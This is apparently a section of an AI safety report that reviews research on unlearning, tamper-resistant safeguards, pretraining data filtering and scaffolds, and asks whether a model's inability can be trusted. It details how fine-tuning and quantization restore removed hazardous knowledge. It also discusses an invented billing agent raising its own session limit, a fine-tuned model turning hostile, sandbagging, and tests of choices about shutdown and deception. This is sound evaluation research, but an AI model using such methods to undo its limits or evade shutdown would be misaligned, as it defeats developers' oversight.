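Developers have a reason to change a model's weights as little as possible during unlearning, because the same weights hold everything they want the model to remember. *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization* suggests that existing methods make only small changes for this reason, and that such changes are easily undone. Quantization rounds a model's weights so that it needs less memory. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.3 and the change disappears. A developer who compresses a model to save money could therefore bring back the knowledge without any further training.

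This idea is hard to test in language models because nobody can say exactly which texts taught a model which facts. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on 50,000 photographs and then tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Its accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%. They then fine-tuned it only on the photographs it was supposed to remember. With several unlearning methods, this raised accuracy on the forgotten airplanes to nearly 100%, although the classifier had not seen them again.

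The same fine-tuning left a classifier that had never seen the 500 pictures at about 50%. The unlearned classifier therefore could not have learned the answers from the retained pictures, and must have kept some trace of the removed ones. The most resistant methods were generally those that had moved the weights furthest from their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues designed new methods to increase this distance, for example by adding random noise to every weight before retraining. These were much more resistant, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

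Studies of the internals of unlearned networks also suggest that unlearning can leave knowledge in place. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a language model's internal representations of the same text before and after unlearning and found them very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, with the large changes near the output. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to suppress the display of knowledge without removing it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), fine-tuning on unrelated material brought back an erased concept, and the weights retraced almost exactly the path they had taken during erasure. If unlearning mostly adds a small change that suppresses knowledge, an attacker only has to disrupt that change to recover the knowledge.

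### Leading methods undone in sixteen steps

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how little disturbance it takes to bring back a suppressed capability. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and saved versions from different stages of the training, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model's internal activity or its weights.

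The table gives results for five of the eight methods. The first three numeric columns show accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing scores about 25%. The last column shows a score from 0 to 1 for long written answers, measured before any attack.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
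| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU, which disrupts internal activity on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR, which trains against simulated tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

A model treated with representation rerouting scored 28% when tested only with prompts, so a tester might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised the score to 66%. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step on 64 examples added more than 25 percentage points. The billing developer's limit allows 10,000 examples, about 78 times as many as the largest attack used.

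Auditors can also use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has thought of. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute then contributed prompt attacks that it kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65. Milder tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text or deleting some of the weights, better predicted which models would be more vulnerable to prompt attacks.

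This is useful for a claim that holds "under any prompt", because an auditor can't try every prompt. If the billing agent still fails after a serious attempt at fine-tuning, a clever customer is less likely to succeed with prompts alone. The five exceptions make the result a cautious estimate, not a guaranteed upper limit. All 65 models also came from the same original. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six unlearning methods and recovered much of the supposedly erased knowledge by emphasising keywords in the prompt, without changing the weights.

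### Exposing knowledge or teaching it again

Some of the fine-tuning attacks by Che and colleagues used biology papers, so they may have taught the models part of what they appeared to recover. One training step on 64 examples is unlikely to teach the answers to a whole biology test, but the objection is stronger against longer attacks. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests add substantial new information to the model. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its unlearning method works less well when someone retrains the model on the forgotten data itself. This shows that the limit is easy to undo, but not that the knowledge was still there, because a model that had never seen the data would also have learned from it.

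In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) test whether a model still has the facts it was made to unlearn. They collected facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split them at random into groups T and V. They made a model unlearn both groups, retrained it on T alone, and tested it on V. Since the facts in T don't reveal those in V, if accuracy on V rises, the model must still have had those facts.

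Their standard for removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer Y from the weights θ only if the unlearned weights U(θ) would have looked no different, apart from random variation, had the true answer been the other year. In the notation of information theory, the two must share no information:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

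No one can compute this for a real model, so accuracy on V serves as an estimate. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. After both models had the same retraining, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts learned in its original training. Retraining still recovered the forgotten dates after much stronger unlearning, which badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

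The result was different for facts that the researchers had added. When they fine-tuned a model on the birthdays of invented people and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. They tested only one set of such facts, so the reason is uncertain, but fine-tuning may store information more superficially than the original training does. An auditor might plant an ability in a copy of the billing agent and then check whether unlearning removes it. The auditor could therefore overestimate how well the same method works on abilities the model already had.

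Recovery on V is strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden, but a failure to recover it is weaker evidence that it is gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so exposing one would not expose the others. Deeb and Roger also say that their test does not cover skills such as coding, because nobody can divide a skill into pieces where learning one doesn't help with the others.

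### Scores that overstate recovery

The 88% figure also slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. For example, if the original model answers 70% of four-choice questions correctly and the unlearned model answers 61.6% after retraining, the ratio is 88%. But guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model has recovered about 81% of the original model's accuracy above chance.

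A model's score on forgotten material can also rise because further training repairs a general ability to answer questions that unlearning had damaged, without restoring the forgotten facts. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned a set of news articles. Training it on general instructions, which were unlikely to contain the news, raised its score on the forgotten articles from 40.2 to 58.1. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge test also rose, from 33.2 to 40.8, so part of the gain could be general. But its score on news it was supposed to keep rose only from 51.6 to 53.8, which suggests that most of the gain was specific to the forgotten articles.

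Multiple-choice tests can also overstate recovery, because a damaged model can choose the right letter and then write an explanation that contradicts it or is incoherent. Someone who needs help with a laboratory procedure would gain little from such a model. These problems make the published percentages less exact, but the suppression methods still fail, because a rise from 26% to 66% is too large to dismiss as guesswork.

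The session-limit test is less exposed to this problem than a quiz. The agent can't raise its limit by picking a multiple-choice answer, and the matched test with the payment program would show whether the fine-tuning had only made it better at using tools.

### Customers who undo a limit by accident

The instruction training in the news experiment was the kind companies do to make a model more useful, not an attack, and the recovery surprised the researchers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that harmless data can bring back forgotten content, and identifies syntax, the form of the sentences, as a hidden cause. If that is right, an auditor can't judge a customer's data by its subject alone. Polite answers about refunds might resemble the removed text in form without mentioning AI.

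Whether the developer can repair the damage depends on who holds the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning, but that applying the same unlearning update again restored some of the effect with little extra work. A developer who fine-tunes the model for a customer could do this every time before handing it back, but a customer who has downloaded the weights would have no reason to. Even where the developer keeps control, a partial restoration is a poor basis for saying that the system "cannot" do something.

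### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build resistance into the model itself. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, is for models whose weights anyone can download. It starts with a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning. The developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and measures how well the attack worked. Then the developer adjusts the model's weights from before the attack so that the same attack would work less well. This repeats with different simulated attackers, while a second part of the training tries to preserve the model's general ability. The quantity to minimise is

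λ₁ · E[L_resist(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).

The first term is the average loss after an attack, which is low when the attacker has gained little. The second is low when the model still performs well on harmless material. The two λs set how much each term counts.

The choice of L_resist mattered a great deal. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's error, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered quickly. Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous answers after the attack, which eventually worked throughout the simulated attacks.

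They tested the TAR-protected model against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, some of them hundreds of steps long. Average accuracy on hazardous biology after the attacks was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for a model protected by RMU alone. Accuracy on other subjects also fell, from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biology experiment and from 68.2% to 60.7% in the cybersecurity experiment, so the abstract's claim that TAR works "while preserving benign capabilities" is overstated.

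Later tests of TAR were less favourable. The TAR model resisted most fine-tuning attacks in experiments by Che and colleagues, where only one of nine raised its biology score by more than 10 points. But it often struggled to write fluently, and its score for written answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12. It still scored 54% on a general multiple-choice exam, against 64% for the original model. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR added no resistance in their image classifiers. Deeb and Roger note that the original tests of TAR had already shown it to be vulnerable to attacks that train only a small number of weights. Che and colleagues also cite work by Xiangyu Qi and others that easily undid defences designed to survive tampering.

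Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, offer a common measure for such defences. Most earlier evaluations tested a model before and after an attack. *TamperTest* checks it every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and multiplies two scores at each check:

resistance(t) = safety(t) × capability(t).

Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral adds up their product over the whole attack, though the reported values behave like averages between 0 and 1. Multiplying safety by capability keeps a model from scoring high by becoming useless, and measuring throughout the attack gives more credit to a model that resists for 400 steps than to one that fails at step 50.

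TAR ranked last of eleven models, with an overall score of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Its safety score was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would have gotten about 25% right, so TAR probably often failed to give a usable answer. A model that guessed on every question would score roughly 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19, and rank above TAR.

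The ranking is less informative near the top. Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering, came first with 0.358. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama model scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, a difference that small could easily be chance. A model also scores higher if it knew little biology to begin with, whether or not it has any protection.

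The billing agent's auditor could adapt the method by replacing the biology questions with session-limit tests and the general tests with the matched payment task. The auditor needs to record the first point at which the capability appears, not an average score. An agent that resists for 400 steps and then starts raising its own limit would have a good average, but its behavior would still refute the developer's claim if the training used no more than 10,000 examples.

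### Worst-case fine-tuning as an estimate of the ceiling

A developer can also test how capable a model becomes when someone trains it as hard as possible, without first determining whether knowledge is hidden or absent. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues describe training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and in cybersecurity, with practice on hacking challenges.

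The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, they may have done slightly better than other open-weight models. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

This is better evidence about a limit than any number of refused prompts, but it remains an estimate. An attacker with more computing power, better data or a later training method could get further. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release. The billing developer has an easier task because its claim covers fine-tuning on at most 10,000 examples. An auditor could train on the 10,000 most promising examples available, then repeat the training with different data and settings to see how much the result changes.

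### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a customer's data can change how a model tends to behave on subjects far from that data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

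GPT-4o could already represent what it would mean for an AI to dominate people, so the training changed a propensity and probably taught no new capability. Similar training could make a system hostile to its own replacement if it can already represent that replacement. The experiment gives no reason to think that training on flawed code would teach a system to represent it. The result is alarming for a developer who relies on good behaviour, and it gives a developer who relies on inability a reason to make sure that the inability is real, because training on harmless-looking data might otherwise lead the system to use a hidden capability.

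### From hazardous knowledge to goals

No published experiment appears to have limited a model's situational awareness or planning and then used fine-tuning to reverse the limit. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to August 2026. They describe unlearning targets ranging from training records and facts to learned capabilities, such as using a particular tool, and conclude that tests of models are not enough to show that removal survives later updates. The closest evidence about skills comes from the sandbagging contest, in which one demonstration restored the hidden abilities. This suggests that skills, like facts, can be easy to recover, though the models in the contest had not been through unlearning.

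Unlearning is probably even more fragile for goals about operating conditions. A developer can remove facts about viruses from a billing agent without affecting most of its work. But goals about operating conditions depend on persistence and causal prediction, which the agent also needs to correct a bill. Changing the weights enough to destroy those abilities would make the agent useless, so the developer could make only a small change, which later training could reverse.

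A model that has truly lost a date can't work it out again, but it might well work out that a session limit applies to its own work. Siddiqui and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to make an image classifier forget typical photographs of airplanes. Even a classifier retrained without those photographs labelled them correctly, because it had learned what airplanes look like from the rest. The ability to connect a limit with one's own work may also be learnable from other examples, since any task in which an obstacle stops a program can teach the general pattern. If so, fine-tuning could produce the capability quickly even if the developer had removed every trace of it, and a rapid recovery would not prove that anything had been hidden.

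An auditor could investigate this by adapting the test that Deeb and Roger designed. The auditor would fine-tune the billing agent on examples in which an agent manages its own memory and computing power, then test it on shutdown and replacement, which the examples never mention. The auditor would also give the same training and test to a control model that has never shown any of these abilities and whose training data contained nothing about them. If only the billing agent improves on shutdown and replacement, it probably had a suppressed capability. If both improve equally, the examples probably taught a general skill. The results would be less conclusive than in the original test, because learning about one operating condition helps with the others. Such a control model is also expensive, since the only sure way to get one is to filter the data before training begins.

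## Limits built in during pretraining

The billing agent's developer filtered the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, rather than removing anything from a finished model. If the filter worked, the model never learned the missing material, so fine-tuning would have to teach it from scratch. In most experiments on biology and medicine, limits of this kind have lasted longer than those created by unlearning. It is much less certain that filtering can work for goals about operating conditions.

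### Measuring the strength of a limit

Most of these experiments measure a model's loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss on a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens).

To measure the strength of a limit, researchers train a second model of the same size on unfiltered data and record its loss (how badly it predicts text) on the restricted subject. They then fine-tune the limited model on that subject until its loss is as low as the second model's. The strength of the limit is the number of tokens or training steps this takes.

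An auditor can use compute slowdown to measure how much a filter kept out of a model, but not how quickly an attacker could put it back. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, the slowdown is 100.

Counting the fine-tuning examples a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one is also a lenient test of the claim that a system "cannot" do something. Suppose an unfiltered version of the billing agent raises its own session limit in 80% of trials, and the filtered version reaches that rate after 20,000 examples. If the filtered version already raises its limit in 10% of trials after 2,000 examples, the developer's claim is already false at that point.

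### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then searched the whole training set for those terms. Almost 92% of the pretraining documents passed this search. The strictest filter discarded the rest, while a milder one sent some of them to a small classifier to be checked again. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

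The strictly filtered model did no better than chance when it judged each possible answer to a biology question separately. It remained substantially resistant to relearning the filtered knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, while earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests, but they warn that removing so much text may have effects those tests miss.

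The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the need for good data might, because their biology documents came from a larger collection of documents and test questions that cost more than $200,000 to produce. The billing developer doesn't have this protection, because anyone can download essays about AI systems that resist shutdown, and in a week an engineer could write a few hundred examples of an agent raising its own session limit.

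Filtering also did not stop the models from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. The filtered models did well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each accompanied by the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, made them much worse at using the abstracts. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with abstracts in the prompt. These experiments confirm that filtering cannot establish the billing developer's original claim, which covers "any prompt".

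### Filtering individual tokens

A document filter misses facts that appear in passing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from English web pages that contained only scattered French phrases. Removing every such page would discard a great deal of useful English.

Rathi and Radford therefore trained a classifier to mark individual tokens as medical or not. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. For the largest, replacing medical tokens produced a roughly 7,000-fold compute slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The largest models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did slightly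 worse at biology but no worse in other subjects.

The effect was smaller under attack. To bring the largest models back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token replacement as after RMU, an unlearning method that a few fine-tuning steps can undo. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many as after RMU. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore does not mean that the limit is 7,000 times harder to reverse.

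When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text, but this makes the model worse at everything else. The slowdown grew with model size in these experiments, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

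Filtered models could still tell that a text was medical. After training to refuse medical questions, the models with token replacement refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. This is plausibly because the model only has to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A billing agent that knew nothing about retraining could probably learn in the same way to pass questions about retraining to a human.

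### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A developer can let a model learn a subject in a part of the network that can be deleted later, instead of keeping the subject out of training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tried this with biology in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), using a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small share of every layer for biology, and articles labelled as biology could change only those reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole network on the remaining articles as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

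An attacker then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match the unfiltered model's performance. Undoing a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science took the same number of tokens, while undoing RMU took only 13 million. The model's general knowledge fell to about the level of a model trained normally with 5% less computing power.

The main advantage over filtering is that mislabelled text does less damage. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine its Spanish to a reserved set of weights. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as if it had read 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. With a filter, it would have learned from all 144 million tokens.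 The damage is smaller because once the reserved weights start to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too.

These models are very small, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design in models with up to 5 billion weights. Removing a module gave results close to filtering the data, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened as the models grew.

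Deleting knowledge from a model depends on knowing where it is stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) wrote personal details of invented people into known weights. Even a simple method could erase the details durably when it targeted those weights, but current unlearning methods mostly missed the right weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge that a model already has into removable parts of the model. But the attention layers and some other shared weights stay frozen during the move, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would presumably remain after the removable parts are deleted.

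Removable weights help an auditor in a way that filtering does not, because the same training run produces a model with the capability and one without it. The auditor can use the complete model as a positive control. If it also fails the session-limit test, the test is too weak to support any conclusion about the reduced model.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data, measured in tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The ordinary steps in between repaired most of the damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

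The table gives their results for models with about a billion weights. The loss columns show the increase over an unfiltered model before any attack. The last two columns show how much medical text an attacker needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

| Method | Loss on medical questions | Loss on biology questions | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
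|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

RMU would have ranked first in a test without fine-tuning, but an attacker could undo it with about a fourteenth of the text needed to undo DETER. DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size. Undoing DETER took 3 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering at 113 million weights, and 20 times as many at a billion. DETER harmed the model's performance in biology less than token filtering did, but it left the model slightly worse at general questions than document filtering alone.

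In absolute terms, all four limits were weak. The 2.09 million tokens that undid DETER equal about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi say that an attacker can still teach the model the subject and that they aim to make this harder.

The figure of 100,000 tokens for document filtering looks hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where a filtered model resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. A model trained on educational web pages can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning much medicine. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead counted correct answers to questions about specific facts. The models and subjects also differed, so an auditor shouldn't compare token counts from one paper with those from another.

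Whether the billing developer's claim holds could depend on which measure is used. If each of the 10,000 permitted fine-tuning examples is 500 tokens long, an attacker has 5 million tokens. That is more than twice what it took to undo DETER, but less than 2% of what the filter in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. For the billing agent, a measure of behaviour, such as the share of trials in which it raises its own limit, is more relevant than its loss on essays about AI.

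### Pathogens and operating conditions

Filtering appears to work best on precise facts that come from a small share of documents. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because describing how to modify a virus requires exact knowledge found only in certain texts, while being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request requires no special knowledge.

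By that standard, filtering is well suited to only some of the knowledge behind a goal about operating conditions. A filter might keep out precise facts, such as how developers test models for deception or monitor their written reasoning. But an agent doesn't need those facts to work out that a session limit will stop it from finishing its refunds. It has to track the limit, remember the task, and predict that a tool will change the limit. Stories about locked doors and manuals about full hard disks teach something about removing obstacles, and a developer who deleted every such text would have little left to train on.

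Removing the word "shutdown" and closely related text from the pretraining data would not help much either. Text about shops closing and workers losing their jobs gives a model most of what it needs to reason about its own replacement, once it can identify itself as what is being replaced. General reasoning may supply the rest, as Sahoo and colleagues argued, but the model still needs some premise about itself to start from.

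Training after pretraining usually provides that premise. Developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant with example conversations, and these often include answers in which the assistant calls itself an AI. Chat assistants' higher scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset are consistent with this. A developer who filtered the pretraining data but then used standard assistant conversations would put some of the missing facts back. The billing developer would have to filter both stages, and even then the agent could learn what it is from its instructions.

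Confining knowledge to removable weights may suit this problem better than filtering the training text. Facts about AI are so widespread that any classifier will miss many of them, and missed text does less damage when the removable weights absorb it. But knowledge of a language or a school subject comes with a distinctive vocabulary. It is unclear whether a model's recognition that facts about AI apply to itself would collect in one part of the network as that knowledge does, and the skill of removing obstacles almost certainly would not.

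### Filtering text about AI

The most direct experiment so far changed what models chose but did not test what they could do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI. For one model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove both general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, such as the computer HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, similar to the share of documents that the strictest biology filter removed. Even so, basic knowledge about AI remained.

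The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. Other questions concern deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. Some of the questions came from articles and the rest from another kind of source. The researchers made extra training documents to match only the articles.

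| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories and articles about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The filter had little effect on general performance. After assistant training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven general tests and the unfiltered one 0.49, though the score on a test of spelling and letters fell from 0.33 to 0.28.

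Adding good examples improved behaviour far more than filtering did. The added text often describes AI systems that consider a harmful action and reject it, so the best-behaved model was trained on a great deal of text about such actions. Its low score is evidence of a changed propensity in a model that had ample opportunity to learn about shutdown and replacement.

The filtered model's lower score is not evidence that it lost a capability either. A model that could not understand the questions would guess, and would choose the misaligned answer about half the time. Filtering moved the score away from 50%, which suggests that the model could still tell the answers apart, even if only because one sounded nicer. Each question also described the situation and gave both options, so the model did not have to work out that it could be replaced or think of a way to prevent it.

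Tice and colleagues say they measured propensities, not the ability to carry out the actions. They suspect that the filtered model has little knowledge of why an AI system might deceive its developers, but they did not test this. Rathi and Radford hypothesize that filtering text about safety tests and monitoring would make models worse at scheming. No published experiment appears to have filtered text about AI and then measured whether the model could still form a goal about how it is run.

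### What a direct experiment would need

The billing developer could run that experiment by training a second model on the unfiltered data and giving both models the session-limit test and the matched payment-program task. If both solved the payment task but only the model trained on unfiltered data raised its own session limit, the filter would have removed that behavior without removing the ability to solve the matched task. An outside auditor would also need proof that the filter ran as the developer described.

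The main obstacle is that models cheap enough to train both with and without the filter may be too weak to take the test. Each model in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of processor time, and none could handle tools or long tasks. Both versions would have failed the session-limit test, so the results would not have shown whether the filter had any effect. The billing agent already handles tasks with several steps, so comparing it with an unfiltered copy would probably be informative, but the developer would have to pay for most of the training again.

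Removable weights could avoid the second training run. The developer would confine what the model learns from text about AI, including the assistant conversations in which it describes itself, to a reserved set of weights, then compare the agent before and after deleting those weights. If the reduced agent still raised its own limit, the developer would know that the capability did not depend on that text. If it stopped, the auditor would then need to find out how little information would make the agent raise its limit again.

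## How tools, memory and added software supply what a model lacks

The invented billing agent might start raising its session limit if it learned one missing fact about itself, and it could learn that fact from a source other than a customer. If an engineer gives the agent a search tool, it can look up the text that the developer filtered out of its training. The inability may then be gone, even though the weights are the same ones the auditor tested. The developer's claim of inability therefore has to cover the whole system.

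Each capability in premise 1 has a substitute outside the weights. Files and web pages that describe the system can supply self-location, notes that the agent reads at the start of each session can supply persistence, and manuals that list what each setting does can supply causal prediction.

A scaffold, the software around a model, can supply planning through repetition. Suppose it asks the model after every step what is stopping it from finishing and what it could try. A model that would never have considered its session limit unprompted now has to consider obstacles dozens of times a day. Each new permission also gives the agent more actions that it could connect with a change in how it is run.

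*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents on the benchmark CORE-Bench, concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable". The scaffold limits the ways an agent can solve a task, and the model determines how well the agent uses them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model in several scaffolds to evaluate the model itself, but treating the scaffold as part of what is measured when evaluating a deployed system, such as the one the billing developer's customers use.

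### What the same model gains from different software

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures the benefit of a tool by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the computing power used in training would have to increase for a model to do as well without the tool. For example, Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and maths, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. The gain was therefore more than 20, and teaching the model to use its tools took about 0.1% of the computing power used in its original training.

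Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one kind of task may also not carry over to others. The models compared are now very old, but the comparison still gives an auditor a reason not to judge a mid-sized model with a search tool by its size.

More recent experiments keep the model fixed and change the software around it. Several use ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. This takes persistence and causal prediction, but the games have nothing to do with how the agent itself is run, so the results provide no evidence about self-location.

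OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces a poor result for GPT-5.6 Sol to the official test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model could see its recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

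OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a similar effect in a later model. Its analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, compares two set-ups on games that are not fully public. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
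|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score depended heavily on its reasoning effort when it had only its own notes, but it scored above 96% at every effort setting when its reasoning was preserved. Preserving the reasoning was also cheaper, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000 for the maximum setting. A company might therefore add this kind of memory to save money, without intending to make its agent more autonomous.

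Scaffolds also affect performance on ordinary office tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compared three of them on questions that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points when runs with a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. One scaffold had a different browsing tool, which may explain part of the gap. The results did not support the study's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

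The tasks most like the billing agent's come from a much smaller experiment. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for three models, run with four scaffolds on 15 retail customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's result varied between scaffolds by the equivalent of up to four tasks, but chance alone could account for about two of those.

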